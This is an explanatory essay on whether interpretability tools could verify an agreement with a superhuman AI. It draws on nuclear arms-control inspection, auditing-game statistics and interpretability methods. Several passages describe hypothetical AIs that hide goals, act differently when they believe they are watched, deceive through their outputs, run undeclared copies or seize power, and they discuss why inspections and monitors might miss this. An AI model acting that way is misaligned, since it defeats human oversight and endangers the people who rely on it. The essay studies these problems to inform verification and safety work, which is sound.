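# Could Interpretability Verify a Treaty with a Superhuman AI?

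## Reading a neural network's internals, and why an agreement might depend on it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, Claude and other AI models. Researchers start from the numbers that make up a network and try to work out what it represents and how it computes its outputs. They hope to use that knowledge to monitor models for signs of dangerous plans, correct faults, and predict how a model will act in situations nobody has tried. A more demanding use, raised in debates about very capable AI, is finding out whether a system would keep an agreement.

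Suppose that humans and a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work, are considering an agreement. The AI would promise not to seize power, and the humans would promise it computing power or some say in how the future goes. To show good faith, the AI hands over its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Human inspectors can study the weights for as long as they like. They have to judge whether the AI's goals fit the terms of the agreement, and in particular whether it would still keep the agreement once it could safely break it.

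Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humans could not do this. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In point 34, he argues that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for example because they "can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". If twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, he expects they would cooperate with each other but not with humans.

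The argument relies on an idea from game theory. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. A program can then cooperate on condition that the other program's code leads to cooperation too, so betrayal no longer gives an advantage. In point 35, Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that humans have set to check another AI's designs. The designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, and the bargain holds if the checker can verify the commitment. He adds that human-level minds cannot verify such commitments.

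Inspectors may not need to follow everything a system thinks to verify a treaty with it. An auditor can catch embezzlement without being able to run the company, and an inspector might likewise be able to tell whether a system will break specific terms without understanding the rest of its thinking. Much depends on whether that narrow question can be answered separately. It also matters whether the obstacle is the current tools, which may improve, or something about superhuman minds that no tool would fix. Yudkowsky seems to believe the latter, at least in part, because he predicts in point 33 that a model's thoughts would be alien to humans even if they could see past the numbers.

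### Deals that people have proposed

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat relations between humans and human-level AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under present law, they argue, a company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side's best strategy is to disable the other first. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that many small trades make peace worth more than victory. They do not rely on a single promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it. Small trades avoid much of the difficulty, because a buyer of a cancer cure can test the cure without knowing what its inventor wants.

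A sweeping promise is harder to avoid in the deal proposed in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A "schemer" is an AI that hides its real aims and acts strategically to advance them, and an early one is too weak to have much chance of taking over. Humans would offer to donate to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, point out security holes it knows of, and not attempt a takeover. Stastny and his co-authors concede that the AI cannot easily make its promise about takeover believable. They propose holding most of the money in escrow while the developer keeps records, so that investigators with much better interpretability tools can later establish whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

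Waiting to see whether an AI keeps its promise works for a weak AI that expects its successors to replace it, but works badly for a superintelligence, since a successful breach could remove the people who would judge it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes a similar distinction between goods that humans can check on delivery and goods they can check only in retrospect. Evidence of misalignment is mostly the first kind, and a promise not to take over is probably the second. For that promise to be worth much in advance, humans need some way to predict what the AI will do from its present state.

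### What the weights contain

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the offset b stay fixed once training ends, while the activation changes with every input. A language model turns text into long lists of activations, layer by layer, then predicts the next word or word fragment. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve these predictions, and later to produce answers that score well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design this procedure but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

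A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept or property. Single neurons respond to several different kinds of thing, as early researchers found when they looked for a separate neuron for each concept. Concepts can instead be represented by combinations of neurons. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. But the pairs overlap, so if "cat" and "chair" are both present, all three neurons fire and the result also looks like "bread". The network can tolerate this overlap because only a few of its concepts are relevant at any moment, but an inspector who reads neurons one at a time will find their activity hard to interpret.

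Features connected by weights form circuits, which carry out pieces of a computation. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it. It is encouraging that people worked it out, but the example also shows how little they can learn about a network's method from its correct answers, even when the network was trained on only one kind of addition.

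### Tools for looking inside

An inspector can use one of two broad strategies: start with a concept and look for it in the network, or take the network apart and then try to work out what the parts do.

Probing starts with a concept, such as honesty. Researchers record a model's activations as it processes honest and dishonest statements, then train a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. They have to think of the concept beforehand, and the probe picks up correlations, so it may respond to something that merely accompanies dishonesty.

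A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation pattern in the network being studied as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

To test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour, researchers can use steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs.

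Newer tools describe activations in words. Some are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into an English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects, as its title indicates, that a description can identify an activation without accurately explaining it.

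These are all white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes down. The argument for using internals is strongest when the model may be lying. Yudkowsky argues in his point 31 that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive, so we cannot determine what it wants from behaviour alone. But a white-box monitor can outperform one that reads the transcript only where the activations support conclusions that the text does not, as with a secret that someone has trained into the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formalises this condition.

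There is some evidence that such a gap exists. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to infer things about documents: a blogger's age group, the period of a book, the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, the model did better when it read descriptions of a handful of its own activations than when it read the document itself. Apparently it had registered more than it could report. But the model had no motive to hide these answers, and a goal that a model is concealing is much harder to detect. Part of the gain may also come from guesses by the model that wrote the descriptions, a problem that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also discusses.

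### Why weights are not source code

When a bank publishes the source code of a payment program, a competent outsider can find the line that refuses transfers above a limit. Someone wrote that line for that purpose and named its variables. A large model, by contrast, may have trillions of weights, which are numbers without names, and nobody wrote any of them to do a particular job. One behaviour can depend on a great many weights, each of which can also contribute to many other behaviours.

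Compiled software is a closer comparison, because it is also a mass of numbers that people cannot read directly. But someone taking a program apart knows that a human designed it and that it probably divides into sensible pieces, and they cannot assume either about a trained network.

Inspectors can copy the network, run it on any input, record every activation and alter any weight, none of which is possible with a human negotiator. But they can't run it on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten fragments, and real prompts are far longer. The programs in the game-theory story could work out from the code what the other player would do. Publishing a network's weights makes it available to read, but inspectors still have to work out what it would do.

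### What a "goal" might be

Inspectors also need to know what to look for. Suppose a model that manages a company's payments behaves impeccably when it believes someone is watching and diverts money when it believes no one is. Quite different mechanisms inside the network could produce that behaviour.

In the inspector's best case, the model represents its aim explicitly, with a feature that stands for "move money to this account" and feeds into its plans. A sparse autoencoder might isolate this feature, and researchers could then test its role by suppressing it and checking whether the diversions stop. The feature would still need a recognisable label, and an aim that matches no human concept could be given a vague or misleading one.

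Alternatively, no part of the network might represent theft. The model might instead have a slight preference for plans that give it more access, a habit of resolving doubtful entries in its own favour, and a readiness to treat unchecked accounts as free to use. Each tendency looks harmless, but together they lead the model to move the money. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers systems of roughly this sort, which run on a "kludge" of drives that depend heavily on context. An inspector would find no single feature responsible and would have to estimate the combined effect of many small tendencies in situations that have not yet arisen. Failing to find a "steal" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model is honest.

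The tendency to steal may also be dormant during the inspection. Activations record what a network computes on one particular input. If the model believes that someone is watching, the computation that leads to theft may never run, and even a complete record of its activations could show no sign of it. The weights would still contain the disposition, but it would appear only on inputs the inspectors have not supplied. The inspectors must either find an input that convinces the model it is alone or trace how the belief that someone is watching affects its choices. Anthropic tried something similar with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers built a probe for the model's recognition that it was in a test, then suppressed that recognition to see what the model would do.

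These arrangements can occur together, and it may not be clear whose goal is at issue. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* leaves open whether the relevant individual is a set of weights, one running copy with a particular prompt, or a larger system built from many copies, and whether words like "want" apply to any of them. Redwood Research raises the case of an AI that schemes in some contexts and only seeks short-term reward in others. This hardly matters if the deal is for something small, such as a single demonstration of misbehaviour, because one copy in one conversation can deliver it. But nearly every copy would have to keep a promise not to take over, in every high-stakes situation and for a long time. An inspector who found acceptable goals in one copy under one prompt would have checked only a small part of what that promise covers.

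## What treaty verification requires

Governments have long made agreements with rivals they distrust, and they have developed ways to check compliance with some of these agreements. The methods are especially well developed in nuclear arms control, where officials have said fairly exactly how much assurance they want, which is less than certainty. Arms control is therefore a reasonable place to look for a standard that an inspection of an AI's weights would have to meet, although parts of arms control depend on facts about missiles and plutonium that have no counterpart in a neural network.

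### The test for the INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, had to convince the Senate that the United States could catch the Soviets cheating. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, he called verification "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

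Nitze told senators in January 1988 that no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles, according to Belcher's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988). He had explained why he could accept this in a speech the month before, reprinted in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. A few untested missiles with untrained crews would not be a serious military force, and they would become less reliable over time.

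This reasoning does not work for hidden copies of an AI model. A copy is a file that will run as well in ten years as it does today. Its holder can test it on private computers, without a launch that satellites could detect. Nitze could tolerate a few undetected missiles because they were of little use to the Soviets, but one undetected copy of a superhuman model could be as useful as the original.

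People also disagreed about which violations were militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as a serious violation. Hafemeister agrees that the radar clearly violated the treaty but judges that it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's standard a requirement that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Inspectors of an AI would need a similar requirement for a model like the one that manages a company's payments, whose tendencies look harmless separately but together lead it to steal.

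Verification also has to continue for as long as the agreement does. On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides eliminated the banned missiles, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2020). The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia repeatedly denied this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. An inspection of an AI model could go out of date much faster, because developers can retrain the model in a day.

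### Four numbers for nuclear inspectors

Inspectors need to put numbers on words like "significant" and "early enough" before they can plan an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977. Cochran (2005) describes these as provisional guidelines in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA (1983) later set them out in a booklet for general readers.

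A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The IAEA put this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Detection time" is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The advisers tied it to the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. That is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and about a year for natural uranium. The IAEA aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a less than 5% chance of a false alarm.

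A textbook on nuclear inspection, by Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, shows how inspectors reach a figure like 90%. A store holds forty cans, each with about two kilograms of plutonium. The government has emptied four of them, which gives it one significant quantity. Inspectors pick eighteen cans at random. They miss the theft only if all four empty cans are among the twenty-two they leave alone, so their chance of catching it is:

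1 − (22 × 21 × 20 × 19) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.92

If inspectors picked only one can, they would have a 10% chance of finding an empty one. The government might refill the empty cans with something equally heavy, so inspectors also bring a neutron detector, which responds to plutonium. The government might also take a tenth of a kilogram from each of the other cans, which only more accurate measurements would reveal. But inspectors know they are looking for missing plutonium, and checking a can doesn't change what is in it, whereas a model might behave differently because it has recognised a test.

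Nuclear inspection often falls short of these figures. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the IAEA's detection probabilities vary from 90% down to 20%, depending on the material. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and it is hard to measure the plutonium there more accurately than 1%. A 1% error is 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. The inspection plan compensates with cameras, sensors inside the process, and a permanent staff of inspectors, but the IAEA wrote in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much surveillance adds to the chance of detection.

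Cochran thinks the IAEA's detection goals are too weak. The agency allows a month to detect a diversion of unused plutonium, although a country might convert the metal in seven to ten days. He argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. On his account, inspectors could meet their goal and still fail Nitze's test.

A standard for an AI agreement can keep the main elements of the IAEA's standard without copying its numbers. It would require a specified high chance of detecting a violation in time to respond, with few false alarms, even though the party being inspected may be hiding it. A party that does not trust the inspectors would also have to be able to check the procedure. The right numbers depend on the stakes, and a 90% chance of detection would be a low requirement for a promise not to seize power. The IAEA acknowledged that its own numbers were partly a matter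 of policy.

### What Iraq left off its list

Sampling can establish whether the cans in a store match the government's list, but it cannot reveal a second, undeclared store. Inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. From the early 1980s, the IAEA checked declared plants for undeclared production as well as for missing material. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the agency had still not decided whether or how to look for secret work outside those plants.

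In 1981 Israel attacked a nuclear research centre in Iraq. Two years later the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations, and that the inspections planned for the main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any diversion of nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered undeclared uranium enrichment programmes whose cost Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, put "in the billion-dollar range". Some of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited routinely. Inspectors had not entered those buildings because routine inspections gave them access only to declared locations. The IAEA's earlier assurance may have been right about the material Iraq had declared, but it could not cover the enrichment programmes.

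The INF Treaty had a smaller failure of this kind. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced it was scrapping its own. According to Hafemeister, American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany.

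After Iraq, the IAEA began to look for what governments had left out. In 1992 its board told them to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Many had been reporting only 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived. The board also reaffirmed the right to make special inspections. In North Korea, plutonium and environmental samples indicated that the government had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. In 1997 a new model agreement, the Model Protocol, gave inspectors more information and access to more places, including some that held no nuclear material.

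None of this lets inspectors prove that a country has no secret programme. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and let inspectors go through operating records and interview the managers and technicians involved. Even so, the IAEA reported only that it had "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to show that it lacks one.

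People who inspect a model's weights start with better access than the IAEA had at Tuwaitha, because they can read every weight. But even when the IAEA could go almost anywhere in Iraq after the war, it still had to decide where to look. Inspectors of a large model also have to decide where to look, among trillions of weights and an unmanageable number of possible inputs. The features they have understood are rather like declared sites, and what they haven't explained might be irrelevant or might contain the goal they are looking for.

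### Applying the standard to a model

Significant quantity is the hardest of the IAEA's numbers to apply to AI, because there is no agreed unit for a harmful goal. For plutonium it is eight kilograms, about as much as a bomb needs. A slight preference for plans that give a model more access might be harmless in a chatbot but disastrous in a superhuman system with thousands of copies running. The danger depends on what else the model can do and what it controls, so inspectors could not set a threshold from the preference alone.

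Nuclear accounting also has an advantage that inspectors of a model lack. For each area of a plant, they can calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If someone removes plutonium, the accounts won't balance unless they also falsify an entry or keep the loss within measurement error. Nothing in a neural network has to balance this way, so inspectors can't add up the goals they have found and see that one is missing.

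Inspectors would also have to detect an AI's disposition to seize power before the AI acted on it, because a successful seizure could remove the people who would respond. Nuclear inspectors attempt less than this. They count nuclear material, which a government needs whatever it intends, and the IAEA wrote in 1983 that it had neither the authority nor the means to evaluate governments' future nuclear intentions.

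A model cannot seize anything while nobody is running it, so inspectors can study it for years if humans keep it switched off. This is probably the greatest advantage of weight inspection as a form of verification. The advantage lasts only until people start using the model, and it disappears altogether if the model keeps learning as it works, because its weights then change after the inspection.

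The IAEA's 90% detection probability is partly meant to deter violations. A government that expects to be caught may decide not to divert anything, so even an imperfect inspection can prevent violations. A model that acquired a harmful goal in training presumably can't choose to drop it before an inspection. The prospect of inspection might still make developers more careful or deter a model from a particular plan. But deterrence gives inspectors little help in establishing whether the goal exists, so they have to rely on their chance of finding it.

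False alarms cause trouble too. The IAEA finds numerous anomalies every year and usually traces them to misprints, measurement errors or faulty instruments. Because inspectors follow up each one, the actual rate of false alarms is far below the 5% they use for planning. With a model, inspectors may have no comparable way to check an anomaly. If a probe for deception has responded to something that only correlates with deception, a second probe trained on similar examples could make the same mistake.

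The IAEA can also report that it is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, for instance because a government has refused access, without having to show that any is missing. Inspectors of an AI could likewise withhold approval when too much of its network remains unexplained. This would protect people against goals that nobody knows how to find, but inspectors would also reject harmless models while their tools are poor.

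Both parties must also accept the result. Inspectors who use a language model to describe another model's activations need grounds for trusting the model that writes the descriptions. The AI might also have good reasons to withhold its weights, since anyone who holds them can copy or retrain it. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which information that proves compliance also exposes a state to attack. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. An AI that intended to keep an agreement might likewise refuse to hand over its weights, so refusal would be weak evidence that it was hiding something.

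### How many trials, and what a clean result is worth

The most direct way to measure a detection probability is to hold auditing games, in which one team trains a harmful goal into a model and another team tries to find it. Suppose the second team succeeds in every one of n games. If its true chance of success in each game were d, it would achieve a perfect record with probability dⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true chance is at least d, this probability has to be 5% or less:

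dⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln d

To show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of violations, auditors would have to play 29 auditing games without a miss. Showing 99% would take 299 games, and 99.9% would take 2,995. With a single miss, the 90% claim would take 46 games instead of 29. Auditors would also have to clear 59 harmless models in a row to show with the same confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 5%. Published auditing games have used far fewer models than the thousands that a 99.9% claim would require.

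A high detection probability still does not say how likely it is that a model which passed is safe. This also depends on how suspicious people were to begin with. Take 2,000 models, half of which have a harmful goal, and an inspection with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. It will miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful models and clear 950 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Of the 1,050 models that pass, 100 are harmful, or about 9.5%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which for a clean inspection is:

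odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × (1 − detection probability) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and shows how much suspicion remains after a clean inspection.

| Detection probability | Games needed without a miss | Suspicion left, starting from 50% | Suspicion left, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 9.5% | 49% |
| 99% | 299 | 1.0% | 8.7% |
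| 99.9% | 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The last column matters most to people who already expect advanced AI to have harmful goals. If they start out 90% sure, an inspection that meets the IAEA's lower target and finds nothing still leaves them close to 50% sure. For people who put the chance at 1%, the problem is false alarms. With a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 85% of alarms will be false.

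A second inspection would need to work quite differently from the first, because a method that misses a goal once will probably miss it again. If the second inspection had an independent chance of catching what the first one missed, a second clean result would reduce an initial 50% suspicion to about 1%. Repeated inspections can also help a developer cheat. If the developer can keep submitting new harmful versions, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

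The games in the calculation also have to be independent. Twenty-nine small models with goals planted by the same training method are closer to one trial than to twenty-nine. A perfect score would show that the auditors can find goals planted by that method, but those goals may leave traces that other goals do not.

An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose auditors detect nine kinds of hidden goal 99% of the time and a tenth kind only 10% of the time. Their average is just over 90%, but a party that knows which kind they usually miss will choose it, and the auditors will then have only a 10% chance of detecting it. Nuclear inspectors plan for this by asking how a government would try to conceal a diversion of nuclear material, then combining measurements that catch different tricks. Rosenthal and colleagues say there are too many possible concealment strategies to list, even for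 cans of plutonium.

For a superhuman model, the trials would have to include systems of similar ability that might recognise an inspection and try to defeat it. The organisers would need to know for certain which of these systems had harmful goals, usually by planting the goals themselves. They would probably struggle to find even 29 such models, let alone 2,995. Goals that arise by accident in training may also look different from planted ones. Any claim of 99.9% detection in a superhuman model would therefore have to depend mainly on an argument for why results from weaker models carry over.

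### Which weights are running

Even with perfect interpretability, inspectors would learn only about the weights they examine. Verifying a treaty also requires evidence that these weights are the ones in use, and that nobody is running another copy or an altered version elsewhere. Studying a network's internals cannot provide that evidence, just as measuring the plutonium in one store cannot rule out a second store.

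A computer can reduce a file of weights to a short fingerprint, which in practice changes if even one weight changes. Inspectors can compare fingerprints to check that the file they inspected is the same as the one on the operator's machines. But a dishonest operator could report the right fingerprint while running something else, so the inspectors need evidence about the computation itself.

Inference means running a trained model, and research on provable inference aims to prove that a given output came from a given input and a given set of weights. One approach is to rerun part of the work. The operator records every input and output, and inspectors choose some records at random, run the inputs through the weights they have examined, and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded outputs came from a different model, 299 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least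 one of them. However, different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to allow small discrepancies, and a cheater may be able to exploit that allowance.

Another approach is for the operator to produce a cryptographic proof that the output came from weights with the agreed fingerprint. In some schemes, others can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so a large model requires a great deal of it. Neither approach covers computation that the operator leaves out of the records, so an operator could prove every recorded output while running an undeclared copy of the model on another machine.

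That second copy is hard to rule out because it is so small. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running it requires specialised chips, which are easier to track. Harack and colleagues build most of their proposals around chips because physical hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. One scheme would install purpose-built verification devices in data centres and set up another data centre, checked by both sides, that can examine sensitive computations without exposing them.

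They judge that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They say "maybe" to whether the same effort would make it possible to verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited, but judge that arrangements to pool resources for a shared project are already verifiable. These judgements are about what states do with hardware and models. Even if inspectors could verify every computation in a data centre and establish which model was running there, they might still not know whether that model intended to keep an agreement.

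Harack and colleagues deliberately make assumptions that are unfavourable to their own proposals: developers can spread training across many small data centres, better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties might still have to cover. Those assumptions leave out one difficulty specific to a treaty with a superintelligence, which is that the inspected party might be better at finding flaws in the verification hardware than the people who built it.

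## How much of a large model the tools account for

Inspectors with the right weights and plenty of time could examine every part of the network, but most of what they could record is long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Interpretability tools turn some of those numbers into features, diagrams or sentences. Researchers have measured how much several of these tools leave out and found that it is a lot, but they know much less about what the missing part contains.

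### Lists of features

A sparse autoencoder works on one activation at a time. Call the activation x, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers from one layer of the model. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned numbers for feature i, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and bᵢ is a learned offset. A feature whose total comes out negative gets a strength of zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding together the patterns dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

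x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|

The squared distance |x − x̂|² is the reconstruction error. The sum after it penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could mix thousands of features for every word, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. Researchers accept some error so that the autoencoder uses only a few features for each word.

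The reconstruction error can be small even when the list of concepts is wrong. In the three-neuron example, "cat" is the pattern (1, 1, 0), "chair" is (1, 0, 1) and "bread" is (0, 1, 1). A text about a cat and some bread produces the activation (1, 2, 1). If the dictionary has no entry for bread, the closest match is 1⅓ times "cat" plus ⅓ times "chair", or (1⅔, 1⅓, ⅓). This accounts for 78% of the activation, measured by squared size, but an inspector reading the list would think the text mentioned a chair and would miss the bread.

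In 2024 two companies built very large dictionaries of features for models they had released to the public. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at any one word fragment, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Guessing the average activation every time would explain 0%. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, deception and power-seeking. About 65% of the 34 million features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million word fragments, which left about 12 million working features.

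OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured its error by replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and letting the model continue. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The lost ability must have depended on something in the activations that the dictionary had missed.

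Even the features that a dictionary does contain can be hard to label. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all of those texts mention the bridge, but other bridges and tourist attractions also activate it weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the research, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A feature labelled "deception" could raise false alarms in the same way. Templeton and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from the existence of such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

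Both dictionaries are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still train sparse autoencoders, but often use them to check the results of newer tools. Some have moved to crosscoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers. Others trace how features affect one another, or have a language model describe the activations in words.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of features shows what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how it gets from there to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show those steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude Haiku 3.5 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

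The researchers began by training a dictionary of features to imitate the model's neurons. Each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the output of the layers after it. They then replaced the neurons with these features to get a "replacement model" with more readable parts. The replacement often gives a different answer from the original, so for each prompt they studied, the researchers added correction terms to make up the difference. They also fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, at its values from the original run. After that, one feature's influence on another can be calculated by multiplication and addition. This let the researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to the answer and draw the strongest contributions as a graph.

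One prompt was a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers found that by the end of that line, the model had already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme, before it had written any of the next one. Someone with only the finished poem probably couldn't have established this.

But the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. The correction terms make the output match the model's without explaining how the model produced it. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model took it from those words. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so a tendency that is inactive on that prompt would not appear.

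### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are easier to use because their output is ordinary prose. The part that writes the description, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a fixed written instruction and insert the activation at a point where a word would normally go. The part that rebuilds the activation, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average of:

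|h − R(z)|²

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to a close match. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

The objective doesn't require z to be true or even to be in English, so training could produce a private code between the two halves. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This first stage alone brought the score to between 30% and 40%, but it may have introduced Opus 4.5's biases into the descriptions. The researchers then tested the finished systems for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions,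 shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The general themes were right more often than the details, which makes sense if naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty is enough to rebuild nearly the right activation. Reconstruction improved during training but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, which is fairly direct evidence that a better reconstruction score does not make the descriptions more truthful. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

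In these tests, the researchers could compare each claim with the text the model had read. They have no such record for checking a claim that the model is planning to mislead someone, which is the kind of claim treaty inspectors would care about most. A verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation does not contain.

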